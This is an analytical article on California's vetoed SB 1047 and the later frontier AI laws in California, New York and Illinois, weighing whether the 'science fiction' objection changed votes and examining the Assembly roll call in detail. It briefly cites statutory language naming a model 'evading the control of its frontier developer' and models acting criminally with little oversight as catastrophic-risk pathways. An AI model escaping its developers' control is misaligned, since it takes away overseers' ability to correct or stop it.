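# Which Arguments Moved Votes on SB 1047 and Later Frontier AI Bills

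## What did the frontier AI bills propose, and what was the "science fiction" charge?

Frontier AI bills are U.S. state bills meant to make the companies building the most capable AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Such harm means mass casualties, or very large property damage, that a model causes or helps somebody to cause. The best known is California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Milder bills followed, and three became law: SB 53 in California (2025), the RAISE Act in New York (2025) and SB 315 in Illinois (2026).

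Opponents of SB 1047 had many complaints, including about costs, start-ups and open-source software. Another was that the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent were science fiction, and so not a fit subject for a law. Supporters worked hard to answer this charge, but it is far from clear that their answers ever changed a legislator's vote or a governor's decision.

### What SB 1047 would have required

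A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable AI models of its day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the drafters used the size of the training run as a stand-in. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion) and used computing power that cost more than $100 million. The bill also applied to a company that further trained such a model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million. When Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, no publicly known model had crossed the main threshold, which made it easy to call the bill's subject "hypothetical" in the debate.

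The developer's duties began before it trained a model. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and had to be able to shut it down completely. Opponents called the shutdown requirement a kill switch. The final text limited that requirement to models and copies under the developer's own control, which excluded copies other people had already downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state attorney general.

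Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care is a familiar legal standard that falls well short of a guarantee. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

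"Critical harm" had a fairly narrow meaning:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

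Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The attorney general could sue violators for damages and a court order. Where a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's cost threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected employees who told the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. These provisions are from the bill as Wiener softened it in August 2024.

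### What the later laws kept

SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's requirements for how safe a company had to be. The text, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on risky releases, no shutdown requirement and no audit requirement. Large developers must instead publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company for breaking its published commitments, but it has much less power to act if those commitments are weak. SB 53 also dropped the cost test for models, so whether a model is covered now depends only on the computing power used to train it. The heavier duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

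New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change inside a single bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, still prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with maximum penalties of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass a chapter amendment, a follow-up law on terms agreed with her beforehand. She signed the amendment in March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the result as an alignment with California. The amending text from the New York State Senate (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with text very close to SB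 53, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law omits the audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

Illinois then brought back the independent audit. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows the same model but requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this requirement a first for a US state AI law.

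| Bill | Main duties on developers | Liability and audits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, testing, reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protection | Damages, plus penalties of up to 10% of training compute cost (30% for repeats); yearly audits | Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
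| SB 53, California | Published safety framework; report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Fines up to $1 million per violation; no audits | Newsom signed it, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | Published safety framework; report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement filed with the state | Fines up to $1 million ($3 million for repeats); no audits | Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026 |
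| SB 315, Illinois | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection | Fines up to $1 million ($3 million for repeats); yearly audits from 2028 | Governor JB Pritzker signed it, July 2026 |

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups the three enacted laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. So it is fair to call the laws "milder" in their duties and penalties.

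The three later bills that became law all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They all list a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way this could happen. That scenario sounds more like science fiction than the harms listed in SB 1047, which did not include it and did not become law. This is some evidence against the theory that the science-fiction complaint was enough to sink a bill. It doesn't refute the theory, since legislators may want much less proof of danger before voting for a disclosure rule than before voting for liability.

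### How a bill moves through the California legislature

A bill that starts in the California Senate goes first to one or more policy committees, which review its substance. If it would cost the state money, it then goes to a fiscal committee. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, a committee may pass the bill, pass it with amendments, hold it in a "suspense file" until a later hearing, or vote it down. Before each hearing, staff prepare an analysis of the bill, which typically lists the organizations for and against it.

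A bill that survives goes to the floor, where the whole chamber debates it and takes a roll call, a recorded vote of each member by name. Most bills need 21 votes in the 40-seat Senate and 41 in the 80-seat Assembly, as the California Globe explains. Because a bill needs a majority of all seats rather than of the members present, a member who doesn't vote hurts it as much as one who votes no.

The second chamber then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill goes back to the first chamber for a concurrence vote on the changes. After that, the governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The legislature has 60 days to override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, according to a flow chart from the California State Assembly (2021).

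SB 1047 passed the Senate in May 2024 and the Assembly on August 28, and the Senate concurred the next day. The two Senate votes were on rather different texts, so a senator who switched sides may have changed their mind about AI or may have been responding to the revisions.

### Three complaints under one name

The science-fiction charge is the claim that the catastrophes a bill aims to prevent are imaginary, or too speculative to legislate on. Its best-known wording came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, on the day the Assembly passed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024), the group's senior technology policy director, Todd O'Boyle, said, "The California legislature is passing laws based on science fiction fantasies." He said the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world" and that California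 should not hamstring its leading industry over a "theoretical scenario". He wanted lawmakers to turn to "real-life bad actors and harms".

That is only a few sentences, but O'Boyle made three separate claims in them.

The "science fiction" charge can mean that **the harm is impossible**. O'Boyle had said this more bluntly in a March 2024 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, published by Chamber of Progress (2024), where he wrote that "machines run amok" and other nightmares had "no basis in reality".

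**The harm is a "theoretical scenario," possible but unproven.** Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House, made the careful version of this argument in an August 2024 letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted. She wrote that she supported rules against "demonstrable" risks but saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties or weapons. Developers did not yet have standard tests that could settle the matter.

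**Attention to it crowds out present harms.** Lofgren also argued that the bill focused heavily on hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, praised her stand and repeated the point in nearly the same terms.

People often combine these claims, as O'Boyle did, but they don't depend on one another, and two of them conflict, since anyone who calls a harm unproven grants that it could happen. A legislator could think an AI-assisted pandemic quite likely and still want to focus this year's political effort on deepfakes.

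They also call for different answers, as Wiener's reply to Lofgren shows. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he answered the charge of impossibility by pointing to different risks. He wrote that, whatever one thought of "Terminator" risks, the bill focused on threats like novel pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had themselves identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models. This was a sensible reply, but it described his bill a little too favorably, since the bill also covered models that commit what would be crimes with little human oversight.

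Examples of that kind are less effective against the complaint that the harm is unproven. Wiener cited experts who had tested the models and come away worried, but he could not point to a catastrophe that had already happened. Supporters eventually have to defend acting before there is proof. In an analysis written after the veto, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted a warning that early precautions may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

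Evidence about pathogens is irrelevant to the crowding-out complaint. Wiener answered that complaint by listing nine other bills before the legislature, on topics such as deepfakes, election deception and automated discrimination. He explained that California takes up bills one at a time and that nobody expects a single bill to solve everything. He also noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those bills too.

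So a supporter could give an excellent answer that didn't address a particular member's objection. A biologist's testimony won't persuade a member whose real worry is deepfakes, and if a member thinks the whole danger is invented, a list of deepfake bills won't help. Critics who made the charge usually made other arguments too. Lofgren also feared for open-source models and thought companies might leave the state, and O'Boyle's March letter had more about competition and start-ups than about runaway machines. A member could find either of them persuasive without having any view on science fiction.

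O'Boyle's famous statement is also limited as evidence because it appeared after the Assembly had voted. Only the Senate's concurrence the next day and Governor Newsom's decision remained. Chamber of Progress and seven other organizations had written to Newsom that week to ask for a veto.

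## How can anyone tell which argument moved a legislator's vote?

An argument can only have changed a vote if someone made it before the vote, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. Legislators hear dozens of arguments about a contested bill, and they have other motives that nobody mentions in debate.

An argument moved a legislator's vote when the legislator would have voted differently if nobody had made the argument. Even a complete record of the actual vote can't show that counterfactual vote, so evidence can only make one guess about it more plausible than another.

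Whether the science-fiction charge lost a bill any votes depends on how legislators would have voted if opponents had never made it. Whether answering the charge helped is a separate question, which depends on how they would have voted if supporters had ignored it. If no undecided member took the charge seriously, even an excellent answer would have changed no votes.

An argument can also move votes without changing the result. A bill that needs 41 votes in the California Assembly and has 50 supporters would still pass if an argument led nine of them to withhold their votes.

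### One yes vote, many possible causes

Suppose a Democratic state senator tells her colleagues that an AI model could help somebody build a biological weapon, praises the bill's safety testing, and votes yes. The safety case may have persuaded her, but her speech and vote are equally consistent with several other causes, and only further evidence can distinguish between them.

| Possible cause of her vote | What else one would expect to find |
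|---|---|
| The safety case persuaded her | She was undecided or opposed until she heard it |
| She usually backs her party's bills to regulate large companies | She votes yes on similar bills whatever the arguments for them |
| A colleague she trusts supported the bill | She follows the same colleague on other technical subjects |
| Amendments removed a cost to employers in her district | She objected to the earlier text and stopped objecting when it changed |
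| She thought her voters wanted the bill | Her office had received calls or polling from the district |
| She wanted the author's help with a bill of her own | The author backs her bill at about the same time |
| She expected the governor to veto it | She also supports other bills that she doesn't expect to become law |

Several of these could be true together, which is a problem for the counterfactual standard. If party loyalty and the safety case would each have been enough to produce a yes, removing either one would leave her vote unchanged. By that standard, neither moved her vote, though she might sincerely mention both. This is probably common among members who were always likely to support a bill. The most useful people to study are therefore swing legislators, whose party, district and earlier votes did not determine how they would vote.

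### What the public record can show

A roll call records whether each member voted yes, voted no or didn't vote, but not why. It is still useful for ruling out explanations. If nearly all Democrats vote yes and nearly all Republicans vote no, party predicts the votes so well that there is little left for an argument to explain, unless the argument is what divided the parties. Members who don't vote are harder to interpret, because the roll call lists a member who is ill the same way as one who is avoiding a quarrel with the bill's author.

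Stated reasons are more direct evidence, but legislators choose them for an audience. A member who opposes a bill because a large employer dislikes it can say instead that the bill is premature. Even a sincere member may have found the reason after deciding. Stated reasons are still useful, and one deserves more weight if it is specific, if giving it could hurt the speaker, or if the speaker acts on it later. For example, if a member says "I will vote for this if you remove the criminal penalties," researchers can compare that statement with the member's later vote.

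Reversals are stronger evidence because they can be compared with the member's own earlier vote. The member's party, district and general outlook stay roughly the same between the two votes. But the bill has often changed, as it had between the two Senate votes on SB 1047, and endorsements or the governor's position may have changed too.

An amendment suggests that an objection mattered to somebody, but that might be a committee chair, a company or the governor, and the bill might have passed the floor without the change. Amendments also often come with new arguments, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed a vote.

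A good example is a 2019 Idaho bill on the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, which drew an objection much like the science-fiction charge. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports that supporters first warned of racial bias in the algorithms. A representative of the state's criminal defense attorneys replied that this was "a theoretical potential problem", while the unfairness of the existing bail system was real. The sponsor then emphasized transparency more, arguing that people needed to see inside the "black box", and the committee narrowly passed the bill. Supporters later agreed to drop the requirement that the software be shown to be free of bias, and the legislature unanimously passed the rest.

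Jacobson and colleagues attribute much of this success to the new way of describing the problem. They may be right, but members also got a weaker bill. The close committee vote came after the argument changed and before the text did, so the weaker text may have won more votes than the new argument, although a committee and a full chamber are different groups of voters. Either way, the supporters stopped relying on the theoretical problem and won without proving it was real.

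A poll can show what the public told a pollster, but that opinion affected a legislator's vote only if the legislator knew the poll result, or sensed the same opinion some other way, and would otherwise have voted differently.

Spending totals can overstate or understate money's influence on votes. Interest groups often give money to legislators who already agree with them, which makes its influence look stronger than it is. They may also concentrate their spending on the bills they are most likely to lose, which makes it look weaker.

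Insiders may know about private threats and trades that left no public record, but they also have reputations to protect. A campaigner wants donors to believe the campaign worked, and a defeated sponsor may prefer to blame lobbyists rather than the bill. Accounts are more reliable if they were written before the outcome was known or if they embarrass the person giving them.

### What happens when researchers choose who hears a message

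Researchers can't observe how a legislator who received a message would have acted without it, so experiments compare groups instead. Researchers randomly choose which legislators receive the message. With enough legislators, the groups should be alike on average in other respects, so a clear difference in behavior is probably due to the message. This comparison estimates an average effect but can't identify which individuals changed their minds. What the researchers counted as a response also matters a great deal, because opening a link is much easier than voting for a bill.

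In one of the largest such experiments, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. Some offices received a story, some expert information, and a control group only background on the think tank. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar.

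Those percentages are relative increases. If 2 in every 100 control offices had responded, a 34 percent increase would mean that fewer than 3 in 100 did so after a story. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories, one about competition between the US and China and the other about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Neither resembles an AI-assisted pandemic. The experiment is decent evidence that legislators' offices will pay attention to a story about AI, and that ethical concerns interest them about as much as economic ones, but it didn't measure whether legislators would vote for a bill afterwards.

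Stories did less well when researchers measured support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, surveyed 623 state legislators about childcare subsidies and related policies. Some read a plain argument for the policies, some read about a Denver couple struggling to find care for their two children, some read both, and a control group read nothing. None of the messages detectably raised support. The story also lowered legislators' stated intention to promote the policies by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the control group. That result was only just statistically significant (p = .044), so the apparent backfire may not be reliable. The lack of a gain matters more, because the same messages had increased support among the general public, which shows that an argument's effect on the public is not a safe guide to its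 effect on legislators.

Party made a far bigger difference in the same survey. Republicans' support was almost 3 points below Democrats' on the seven-point scale. But participation was voluntary, and only 1.7 percent of California's legislators, about two people, took part.

Cosponsoring a bill is a more serious commitment than answering a survey, because it puts the legislator's name on the public record. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, studied cosponsorship while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He told the Niskanen Center that he met about 75 legislators and briefed them on real bills, randomly assigning who got information about which bills. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) found that the briefings increased cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, when the usual rate was nearly 10 percent.

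The messenger may have mattered as much as the information. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four further experiments in two legislatures, this time with lobbyists providing the information. One experiment involved 81 members of a Southern legislature. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met some of them in person to discuss bills on the subject, and a nonpartisan staff member gave the same information to others. In the other three experiments, in a Northern legislature, lobbyists for colleges emailed some of roughly 200 members information about higher education bills and budget items, and the researchers counted supportive tweets.

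The lobbyists had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. In the Southern experiment, the adjusted effect of the veteran's briefings on cosponsorship was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so an increase of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The adjusted effects in the first two Northern experiments were −1.4 and −0.9 points, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.7. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted support, so it had little chance of detecting an effect.

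Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information did work when it came from the staff member, but their evidence is weaker than the raw difference suggests. Members he was assigned to brief cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills, against 16.3 percent in the control group, but two of his bills happened to be ones that were popular anyway. After adjusting for this, the estimated gain was 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. Zelizer's earlier result makes a real effect of about that size more believable, but the contrast between staff and lobbyists is still too uncertain to rely on heavily.

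Where lobbying happens may also matter. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose and co-authors in which lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points. The lobbying had this effect over dinner but not in the capitol building, so better information can't be the whole explanation.

### Experiments that counted votes

The largest effects on votes come from constituents. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University studied a New Hampshire campaign in which citizens emailed state legislators to lobby them. He told MSUToday (2023) that the emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes a later experiment in Michigan that used phone calls. Its abstract, quoted in Washington Monthly, reports an increase of about 12 points in support for the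 bill.

An effect of 12 points would shift nine or ten votes in an 80-member chamber if it applied equally to every member, but that assumption is doubtful. Members of a large, professional legislature already hear from many people about a nationally famous bill, so one more round of calls might do very little.

*How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, which uses a survey of state legislators, gives further reason for caution. Receiving more messages made no difference to legislators' responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on less prominent ones. The proposed explanation is that email has made mass campaigns cheap, so legislators now care more about whether they trust the messages than about how many arrive.

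A constituent's call also tells the member that a voter cares about the bill, and the member could respond to that without finding the caller's reasons convincing. An experiment in New Mexico tested the effect of similar information on its own. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave the results for each district to a randomly chosen half of the legislature. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion. So information about voters can change votes even when nobody offers a new argument about the policy.

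These estimates measure the effect of one extra message. An argument that has been in the newspapers for months might have a larger total effect, or members might have stopped listening to it. Camp and colleagues also point out that their lobbyists arrived when the bills were largely written, and that lobbying may have more influence on drafting, committee leaders and amendments.

Attributing a vote to one argument also raises a more general problem, which statisticians call the "piranha problem". People credit party leaders, lobbyists, the press and public pressure with influence over legislators, but these can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same votes. Anyone who claims that one argument was decisive has to explain why the other influences were weak in that vote.

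### Trusted colleagues and the advantage of doing nothing

Legislators get much of their information from other legislators. For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed members of the US House about particular votes soon after they had cast them. He found that fellow members were among the most important influences on their decisions. Members had no time to study most bills, so they often took a cue from a colleague who knew the subject and shared their general outlook.

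Interviews alone can't show that one legislator caused another to act, since colleagues who think alike may reach the same conclusion on their own. Zelizer tested whether legislators influence each other in two field experiments, summarized in *Cue-Taking Persists Late in Policy Debates*. He gave information to randomly chosen legislators, and its effects spread to colleagues in their networks.

Cue-taking, in which legislators follow a trusted colleague's position, makes an argument's influence harder to trace. Suppose a biologist persuades one respected committee member, and ten colleagues who never heard the biologist vote the same way as that member. The argument has then moved eleven votes, though ten of those legislators couldn't truthfully say it persuaded them. If they repeat the committee member's reasons in their speeches, all eleven will seem to have found the argument convincing.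 A few committee chairs and respected specialists may therefore deserve more attention than the average member.

Studies have not consistently found that money changes policy outcomes. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors, followed 98 issues in Washington over several years and found only a weak relationship between resources and outcomes. Wealthy groups often faced other wealthy groups, or were defending policies they had shaped in earlier fights. Smith, a former Missouri state senator, studied his own state in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*. He found no statistically significant effect of contributions on policy outcomes, but contacts from constituents seemed to matter a good deal. His comparison was not a randomized experiment, so it is weaker evidence than Bergan's.

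Baumgartner and his co-authors also found that the existing policy usually survived. A bill must pass every stage to become law, and opponents can stop it at any one of them. A bill's defeat therefore needs less explanation than its passage, and it is only weak evidence that the opponents' loudest argument moved votes.

### Tests for the frontier AI bills

Nobody assigned the arguments about SB 1047 or its successors at random, so the evidence has to come from less tidy comparisons. The most persuasive case would be a swing legislator who opposed a bill, heard an answer to the science-fiction charge, and then supported the same text while little else had changed. The following questions help to show how close a real case comes to that:

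1. **Did the argument reach the person before the decision?** If it didn't, it cannot have been the cause.
2. **Did the same person change position?** A member who supported the bill throughout may have liked the argument without needing it.
3. **Did the bill change in between?** If the new text removed something the member had objected to, the amendment is usually the better explanation.
4. **What else changed?** An election, a company's endorsement or a signal from the governor could have had the same effect.
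5. **Did similar bills without the argument fare differently?** If bills pass at much the same rate whether or not anyone makes or answers the charge, it probably matters little. The bills must have similar duties and costs for this to be a fair comparison.
6. **Does the stated reason fit the person's other decisions?** Someone who rejects one bill because its catastrophes are imaginary should be reluctant to support another bill about the same catastrophes. If they support it anyway, they probably cared more about what the first bill required.
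7. **Could the argument have changed the result?** For a legislature this depends on the margin. For a governor it takes only one person, but there are no colleagues to compare, so the governor's decisions on other bills have to serve instead.

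## How lopsided were the votes on SB 1047?

SB 1047 won every vote it faced in the legislature in 2024, but accounts differ on how comfortably. Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) says lawmakers "overwhelmingly approved" the bill, while ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* says it "squeaked by" in the Assembly. The final totals fit the first description, but the bill had exactly 41 votes, the minimum it needed, at the moment the Assembly passed it.

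The difference matters because an argument that persuaded a single member could have decided a one-vote result, but not a comfortable one.

### The votes from April to August

The totals below come from LegiScan's *Votes* and the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. They leave out one procedural vote in May, when Senate Appropriations voted 7–0 to place the bill on its suspense file.

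| Date in 2024 | Vote | Yes–no | Members not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 | Two, both Republicans |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 | Five |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 | Two, both Republicans |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32–1 | Seven |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 | Three, all Republicans |
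| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | Two |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 | – |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48–16 | 15 |
| August 29 | Senate floor (concurrence) | 30–9 | One |

Until the end of June, only one legislator in either chamber had voted against SB 1047. Opposition then became more open at almost every stage.

The early votes were less unanimous than they look. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* lists the members of the Senate Judiciary Committee by party, and two other Open States records do the same for Senate Appropriations and Assembly Privacy. In those three committees, every Democrat voted yes and none of the seven Republicans voted. So a 9–0 result meant that Democrats were united and Republicans had not taken a position.

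These votes were also on different texts, because Wiener amended the bill ten times between March and late August. A yes in committee commits a member to less than a yes on the floor. A member with doubts about a bill may still let it proceed to the next hearing to see whether its author fixes it.

### Which Assembly total is right?

Sources give at least six different totals for the Assembly vote. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave 41–9. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* gave both 41–9 and 41–16. Campus Technology reported 45–15, CalMatters (2024) reported 48–15, and a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, reported 49–15.

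The official Assembly vote on SB 1047 was 48–16. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), the chamber's daily record, records the vote with every member's name, and a revised copy has the same count. FastDemocracy adds that 15 members did not vote, which brings the total to 79 because one of the 80 seats was vacant.

Most of the other totals were probably recorded later that day, while members were still adding votes. The 49–15 figure is harder to explain that way, since it has one more yes vote than the final list. A miscount seems likelier than a member switching from yes to no, because the Journal normally prints such changes under the bill and has none under SB 1047. Wiener's office was also one vote off the next day, when *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave the Senate's concurrence as 29–9 instead of 30–9.

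Sorted by party, the Assembly's final list looks like this:

| | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (62) | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans (17) | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The seven Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. The nine who did not vote were Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Sabrina Cervantes, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Liz Ortega, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. The two Republicans who voted yes were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron.

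The vote was bipartisan, as Wiener's office said, but only two Republicans supported the bill. It divided Democrats more than it attracted Republicans. A quarter of the Assembly's Democrats did not vote for it, even though a Democratic senator wrote it and their own speaker, Robert Rivas, supported it.

### How 41–9 became 48–16

The Assembly lets its members add votes after a bill has passed. It works like this:

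1. The clerk opens the roll, and members on the floor press a green button for yes or a red one for no.
2. The presiding officer calls on members to vote, usually three times. The clerk then closes the roll, and the presiding officer announces the count. This count decides whether the bill passes.
3. Members who missed the roll may add a vote afterwards, and members who voted may ask to change theirs, provided that the result stays the same.
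4. The Journal prints the final list of names. It notes changes, such as Irwin's switch from yes to not voting on a cannabis bill that day, but it doesn't mark which votes members added late.

Late votes are routine and can greatly change the totals. CalMatters publishes a transcript of the session that includes the counts the presiding officer announced, so readers can compare them with the Journal.

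| Bill, August 28 | Announced | Final | Yes votes added | No votes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1002, firearms | 58–0 | 76–0 | 18 | 0 |
| SB 1187, tribal housing | 55–0 | 77–0 | 22 | 0 |
| **SB 1047, frontier AI** | **41–9** | **48–16** | **7** | **7** |
| AB 2146, product safety | 50–0 | 77–0 | 27 | 0 |
| AB 1780, legacy admissions to college | 41–0 | 62–0 | 21 | 0 |
| AB 1825, library book bans | 46–5 | 64–9 | 18 | 4 |

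SB 1187 came up immediately before SB 1047. It had no organized opposition, yet members added 22 of its 77 yes votes after the roll closed. Those members may have been in meetings, in the hallway or slow to reach their desks.

The final total of 48 therefore overstates the active support for SB 1047. Seven of those yes votes came after the bill had passed, so they couldn't have affected the result. Some may have come from keen supporters who were out of the room, and others from members who waited to see whether their votes were needed. The Journal doesn't identify the seven or show why they voted late.

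Late votes may occasionally be tactical. An older analysis carried by KQED found that Assembly members regularly changed their votes afterwards on bills involving powerful lobbies or hot-button social issues. A late vote lets a member please one side at little political risk, and a late no may carry even less, because the bill's author has already got it through.

The announced count of 41 yes votes isn't good evidence that members doubted the bill. Only fifty members had voted when the clerk closed the roll on SB 1047, but turnout that low was normal for the afternoon. Fifty had also voted on the next bill, AB 2146, which nobody opposed, and 49 on SB 897, an uncontroversial school transfer bill earlier in the session. AB 1780 also had an announced count of 41 yes votes, with none against, and finished with 62.

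There are better signs that the vote was tight. Assemblymember Steve Bennett, who presented SB 1047, told colleagues he believed it was "a close bill". Jim Wood, who was presiding and supported the bill, then called eight times for members to vote before the clerk closed the roll, compared with four times for AB 1780. Wood seems to have been waiting for the 41st vote, although the transcript doesn't include the running count.

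Members who voted while the roll was open favored the bill by more than four to one, but those who voted later split seven to seven. SB 1047 gained fewer yes votes than any other bill in the table.

The strongest evidence of reluctance is that 13 members, seven Democrats and six Republicans, never voted on SB 1047. They were among the same 77 members on the final vote lists for SB 1187, just before it, and AB 2146, just after it. The other 64 voted on SB 1047. All 13 could have added a vote, as they did or could have done on the neighboring bills.

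Several of the 13 were clearly present. Nguyen presided over part of the debate on SB 1047. Rodriguez presented AB 2146 right after the vote, and Phillip Chen, a Republican, presented the next bill. But Cervantes and Ortega do not appear in any of 23 roll calls from that afternoon, including the unanimous ones, so they were probably away. Counting them as silent opponents would be a mistake, especially since Ortega had voted for SB 1047 in committee.

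SB 1047's real margin was probably between one vote and eight, small enough for an argument that reached a handful of Democrats to have mattered. On the announced count, one fewer yes would have left the bill short, but Wood could have kept the roll open, and some of the seven late supporters might have voted yes in time. On the final count, eight supporters would have had to withhold their votes for the bill to fail.

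The Senate's margin was larger. Its concurrence vote of 30 was nine more than the bill needed and also exceeded the 27 needed to override a veto. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the 54 required there. Even if every supporter had voted the same way again, an override would have needed support from at least six Assembly members who had voted no or not voted.

### How unusual is a Democratic no vote?

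Seven Democratic noes out of 62 may sound like a small rebellion. By California standards it was a large one.

An analysis by CalMatters (2024) covered more than a million votes that sitting legislators cast in committee and on the floor since 2017. Democrats cast no votes against measures less than 1 percent of the time, while Republicans did so 21 percent of the time. The state's website listed neither a yes nor a no for Democrats in about 4.5 percent of cases and for Republicans in about 12 percent. CalMatters (2026) reports nearly the same rates of voting no.

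| SB 1047 in the Assembly | Expected from the CalMatters averages | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats voting no | Fewer than 1 | 7 |
| Democrats not voting | About 3 | 9 |
| Republicans voting no | About 4 | 9 |
| Republicans not voting | About 2 | 6 |

The averages include many uncontroversial bills, so any controversial bill should exceed them. Still, Democrats have strong reasons to avoid voting no. They hold large majorities in both chambers, so most bills come from a fellow Democrat who may take a no vote personally. Former lawmakers and Capitol insiders told CalMatters in 2025 that members who vote no risk retaliation from the bill's author and anger from wealthy lobbying groups.

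In 2023 Bains cast the only Democratic no vote on Newsom's bill to penalize excessive gasoline profits, and her party then briefly removed her from a committee.

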